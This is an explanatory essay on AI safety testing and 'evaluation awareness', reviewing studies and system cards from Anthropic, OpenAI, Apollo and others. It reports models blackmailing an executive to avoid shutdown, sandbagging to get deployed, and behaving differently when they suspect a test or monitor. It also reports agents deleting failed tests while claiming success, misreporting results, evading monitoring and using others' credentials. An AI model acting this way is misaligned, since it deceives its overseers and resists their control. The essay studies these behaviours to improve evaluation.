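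The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) lists the experiment as an AI incident, on the grounds that it harmed virtual communities and property. That seems wrong because, as Searle argued, a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down. But the programs really did produce the agents' choices, and those choices are worth studying.

Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that Emergence World is useful for exploring what agents might do but not for forecasting their behaviour. Adrian Kosowski of the company Pathway warned against reading too much into single runs, and said that such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce the results, disturb them and explain them. Researchers could start by running the Gemini world ten more times and making stealing bring in less energy than working in half of those runs.

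## AI safety tests in invented scenarios and behaviour in real use

Simulated customers and towns can mislead researchers by leaving out something that matters in real ones. A test can also mislead them if the agent notices that its surroundings are invented and acts differently. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It is a particular problem for tests of serious misconduct such as blackmail, because developers cannot reasonably run those tests on real people.

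### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its name for AI agents knowingly acting against the organisation they work for. In the best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it. The model could then threaten to expose the affair.

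Anthropic tested 16 models and found, in a passage quoted by Willison, that models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. These rates describe a deliberately extreme situation, not ordinary office work. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi relays an outside test suggesting that the models' concern for their own survival depended on one line in their instructions.

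In one version of the scenario, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. Both rates are well below the 96 percent found without this instruction, so the instruction itself may have made blackmail less likely.

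It is tempting to conclude that Claude Opus 4 behaved well because it thought it was in a test. But the researchers did not decide which runs fell into which group, and something else may have affected both what the model said and what it did. Suppose that the model happens to reason carefully in 1,000 runs and hastily in another 1,000. Careful reasoning turns up the holes in the story, and also the reasons not to blackmail anyone. Suppose too that the model's opinion about the test has no effect at all on its conduct:

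| | Says it is a test | Says it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runs (1% blackmail) | 9 of 900 | 1 of 100 |
| Hasty runs (60% blackmail) | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 |
| All runs | 69 of 1,000 (6.9%) | 541 of 1,000 (54.1%) |

The totals are close to Anthropic's figures even though the belief has no effect. A model already heading towards blackmail could also call the situation real because that fits its plan, in which case the plan would influence the stated belief.

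What a model writes about being tested may not guide its behaviour. In 2026, researchers added or removed sentences about testing partway through the written reasoning of eight open-weight models, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. Either suspecting a test had little effect on these models, or editing the sentences did little to change the suspicion.

### Switching the suspicion off

To find out whether a model's belief that a scenario is invented affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that belief and leave everything else alone. Anthropic tried this in July 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that never chose blackmail in the same scenario. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that the researchers found patterns of activity inside the network linked to particular concepts, including "fake" and "fictional". When they switched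 off these and similar patterns and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

This is better evidence than the split in Opus 4's answers because the researchers switched the patterns off. It is still not conclusive, since the patterns may have functions other than recognising a test. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that a model without any patterns of this kind still writes fluently but can no longer reason in several steps. Switching off an equal number of unrelated patterns would show how much of the blackmail came from general damage to the model.

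The Insider also reports that in May 2026 Anthropic said the blackmail had stopped after a change in training. But a score of zero could mean either that the model would not blackmail anyone or that it recognised the scenario as invented, and the second seems to partly explain Sonnet 4.5's record.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes similar results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour.

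But awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on badly designed tasks, many of which it could complete only by cheating. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and there was a clearly visible grader in its surroundings. A test with those features would therefore exaggerate how badly this model behaves in real use.

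### How models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. Both did worse on ordinary chats, where the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans scored 0.81.

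The models used formatting and synthetic web pages as signs of a test, and the best could name specific benchmarks. They also classified too many interactions as tests. Asking a model directly can itself suggest a test, so the scores measure whether it can distinguish tests from real use when asked. They don't show whether it would consider the question unprompted.

Models increasingly raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. Hobbhahn gives a rate of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some later experimental models, which also searched for files with names like "grader.py". *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, describes Apollo's tests of Meta's model Muse Spark. In its reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave. It misbehaved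 in some of these tests anyway, taking covert actions and deliberately underperforming so that its developers would still deploy it.

Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. The same overview reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of the model Mythos and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

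### OpenAI's comparison of six models

OpenAI found that all six models it compared behaved worse in a test than in real use, whereas most of these worries concern a model that behaves better in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and that the models' rate of respecting warnings was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in comparable real use.

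In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Overall success in the test was 46.1 percent, but it was 61.3 percent in attempts where the model correctly worked out that the aim was to respect warnings and 22.8 percent where it thought the aim was to resist prompt injection.

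Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The agent should ignore those instructions and carry on with the user's task. But suppose an agent opens a settings file and finds a note forbidding changes without approval. The agent should stop if the note is a real warning, but carry on if an attacker planted it to obstruct the work. An agent that mistakes a test of whether it heeds warnings for a prompt injection test will ignore a real warning while trying to be safe.

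The difference between 61.3 and 22.8 percent has the same weakness as the split in Claude Opus 4's answers, because the runs in which the model takes the warning seriously may also be those in which it guesses the aim correctly. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an experiment. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct or the incorrect objective changed success substantially, in opposite directions.

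This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about what the tester wants affect its conduct. Yet telling an agent that the test measures respect for warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, and such an instruction might also help in real work. The finding that merely announcing a test had no effect also needs careful interpretation, because most of the models already suspected a test in most cases, so the announcement often gave them no new information. Adding the same announcement to real tasks, where suspicion is rare, would be more informative.

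Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match the test only approximately to real cases, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. A developer usually builds a test around known failures, while many real warnings may be easy to follow, so part of the gap could come from harder test cases rather than awareness. However, the gaps were largest in the models that most often named the wrong objective.

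In a December 2026 article on how it measures alignment, OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The test was therefore somewhat useful for ranking models, as the simulated robot arms were, but it poorly estimated how often any one model would ignore a warning. A developer also cannot correct the next model's score by adding the last model's gap between test and real use, because the largest gap among the six models was more than three times the smallest.

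OpenAI and Apollo also use a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI explains that a model can do this without thinking about a test, for example when an agent follows a user's instructions because a monitor might catch it if it didn't. The model can also be wrong about the monitor or the grading, just as many models in the warnings test were wrong about the test's aim.

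### One added line

In a small experiment on two Claude models, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) found that announcing a test can greatly affect their behaviour. The experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot that offered an obvious shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

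| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding. The line mentions "agent behaviour", which hints that the tester cares about conduct as well as the result, whereas OpenAI's bare announcement gave no objective. The tasks also differed, and the models came from different companies.

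The experiment took a couple of days and used one honeypot and one wording, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The post's original title described Fable 5.2 as paranoid, but peralice changed it after becoming less sure of this.

Fable 5.2 had also seemed much more honest than earlier models on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Peralice at first suspected that the graders had wrongly marked some honest runs as cheating, but then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming benchmark task that was not designed as a honeypot. On this evidence, peralice thinks that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, some of its apparent improvement comes from avoiding the kind of cheating that honeypots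 make easy to recognise.

### How suspicion distorts a score

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a fraction s of cases, then

overall rate of misbehaviour = 5% · s + 30% · (1 − s).

If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 30 percent when it does not, its overall rate depends on how often it suspects one. In a test that it suspects 70 percent of the time, it misbehaves in 3.5 + 9 = 12.5 percent of cases. In real use, where it suspects a test only 10 percent of the time, the same model misbehaves in 0.5 + 27 = 27.5 percent of cases, more than twice the test rate.

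The calculation assumes that

- the real situations are as tempting and as difficult as the invented ones, so that 5 and 30 percent apply in both,
- the suspicion itself changes the behaviour, and does not merely accompany careful reasoning, and
- all suspicion has the same effect, whatever the model thinks the test is for.

On these assumptions, a model that suspects a test more often during testing than in real use must look safer during testing. OpenAI's six models suspected a test far more often during testing, yet they looked less safe there. Swapping the 5 and the 30 would reverse the direction but would not explain why success depended so much on the guessed objective. The third assumption must be dropped, and the first is also in doubt because the matching was only approximate.

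Suppose instead that a model that suspects a test misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it guesses the aim correctly and 60 percent of the time when it guesses wrongly:

| The model's view | Misbehaviour | Share of test cases | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test, right aim | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Suspects a test, wrong aim | 60% | 50% | 7% |
| Suspects nothing | 30% | 30% | 90% |
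| Overall | | 40% misbehaviour | 31% misbehaviour |

The model still suspects a test in 70 percent of test cases and 10 percent of real ones, but now the test overstates its misbehaviour. A developer who knew only how often the model suspected a test could not tell whether the test overstated or understated its misbehaviour.

### Building tests from real records

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes a method that gives a new model the opening of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and has the model continue it. Researchers could similarly rerun a shopkeeping agent from the moment a customer asks for a free cube. The method is meant to make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested, and to cover situations that test designers would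 not think of.

Agents make this harder because, as with recorded traffic in driving tests, an old record doesn't show the result of an action that the original agent never took. OpenAI therefore has a second language model invent the result, based on the recorded actions and a snapshot of the code. The test starts from a real situation but becomes more artificial as the new agent's actions diverge from the original's. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the invented results can reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and that a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

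Anthropic similarly bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company still says that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

Some evidence suggests that tests based on real incidents can be useful. After pausing internal use of a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into tests, and it reports that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. But it also changed the model's training and rebuilt its monitoring, so the safer behaviour can't be attributed to the tests alone.

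A scenario based on real records also cannot cover situations missing from those records. If no user has ever given an agent the chance to blackmail anyone, replaying real work will not show what the agent would do with that chance. Researchers would have to add the opportunity themselves, and the model may detect the test from that addition.

### Measuring or changing what the model believes

Another approach keeps the scenario the same and changes the model's internal activity. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* is named after the idea that people change their behaviour when someone studies them. The researchers found directions in the internal activity of open-weight models that correspond to awareness of being tested. They strengthened or weakened this activity and measured the effect on safety-related tasks.

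In principle, developers could use this to get the two numbers in the invented example, by running the same scenario with the suspicion turned up and turned down and reporting how often the model misbehaved each time. They would also avoid relying on what the model writes, since doing so can cause a large error. Suppose the model in the first example suspects a test 70 percent of the time but mentions it only 40 percent of the time. Half of the runs without any mention then involve silent suspicion, and the misbehaviour rate in those runs as a whole is 17.5 percent. A developer who assumed that all the runs without a mention were free of suspicion would take this as the misbehaviour rate when the model suspects nothing, which is actually 30 percent.

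It is hard to tell whether the change has worked. A model that stops mentioning the test may have stopped suspecting it, or may only have stopped writing about it. If the change also makes the model more confused, that confusion could explain its behaviour. Researchers could check for confusion by making the same change during harmless tasks, where a model that reasons as well as before should get the same results. They should also measure what the model infers the test is for, since a single measure of suspicion would have missed most of what OpenAI found.

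Models sometimes suspect tests in real use too, so removing suspicion during a test doesn't reproduce real use. Six OpenAI models wrote that they were in an evaluation in up to 23.5 percent of real-use cases. A model that makes this mistake may comply with a harmful request because it thinks nobody will get hurt, a danger that *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also raises. The better goal is a model that behaves the same way whatever it suspects. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, and allows the model to say that it suspects a test.

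### Watching real use

Anyone with access to records of real use can study it without simulating it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2 percent contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2 percent contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others added code to the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

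No invented scenario could establish rates like these. But even 8,600 sessions are too few to rule out rare behaviour. If an agent does something disastrous in one session in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 8,600 sessions is about 58 percent. Researchers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance, and by then the agent would probably have caused the damage they wanted to prevent.

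OpenAI lists further problems. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the agent would have done next. Different models get different users and tasks, so a model with a higher rate of misbehaviour may only have been given harder tasks. Evidence from real use also comes too late to help decide whether to release a model, unless the developer first releases it to a small number of users or its own staff.

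According to Kumari, Anthropic treats monitoring as evidence that does not depend on realistic tests. This seems right, provided the monitoring can catch a model that behaves well only when it expects to be caught, but Anthropic concedes that its models may understand how they are monitored better than its researchers think.

OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. An auditor changes the task and surroundings, watches how the model responds, and tries again. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Like the simulated towns, these audits can show that a failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it, because the number of failures found depends on how hard the auditor searches.

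### What developers should disclose

Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, their reports on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests. Critics accept that the cards now cover evaluation awareness, but complain that readers still can't tell how much to discount the results.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this case about the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review the transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

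A transcript in which the model noticed the test but did nothing about it would score lower, so the 43 percent is not the share of tests that the model recognised. Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The omission is serious because the same 43 percent is consistent with a model that is far more dangerous than it looks or, if it resembles OpenAI's six models, one that is somewhat safer.

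OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scores similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That follows only if awareness makes the scores look better, and OpenAI's own comparison gives some reason to doubt that it does. The card would do more to resolve the question if it included the same comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra.

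According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, evaluation awareness was also the main concern about the alignment assessment when METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", because honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them.

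Developers have a good reason to keep their scenarios private, because published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise them. But this does not justify withholding the size of the effect. Without printing any prompts, a card could give the misbehaviour rate with suspicion turned up and turned down, the objectives the model most often guessed, and the results of checks for general damage. For models already in use, it could add the rate in comparable real cases and explain how the developer matched them. The methods are still crude, so the ranges would be wide, but readers would learn more from a wide range than from a single test score with a warning that it may be wrong.
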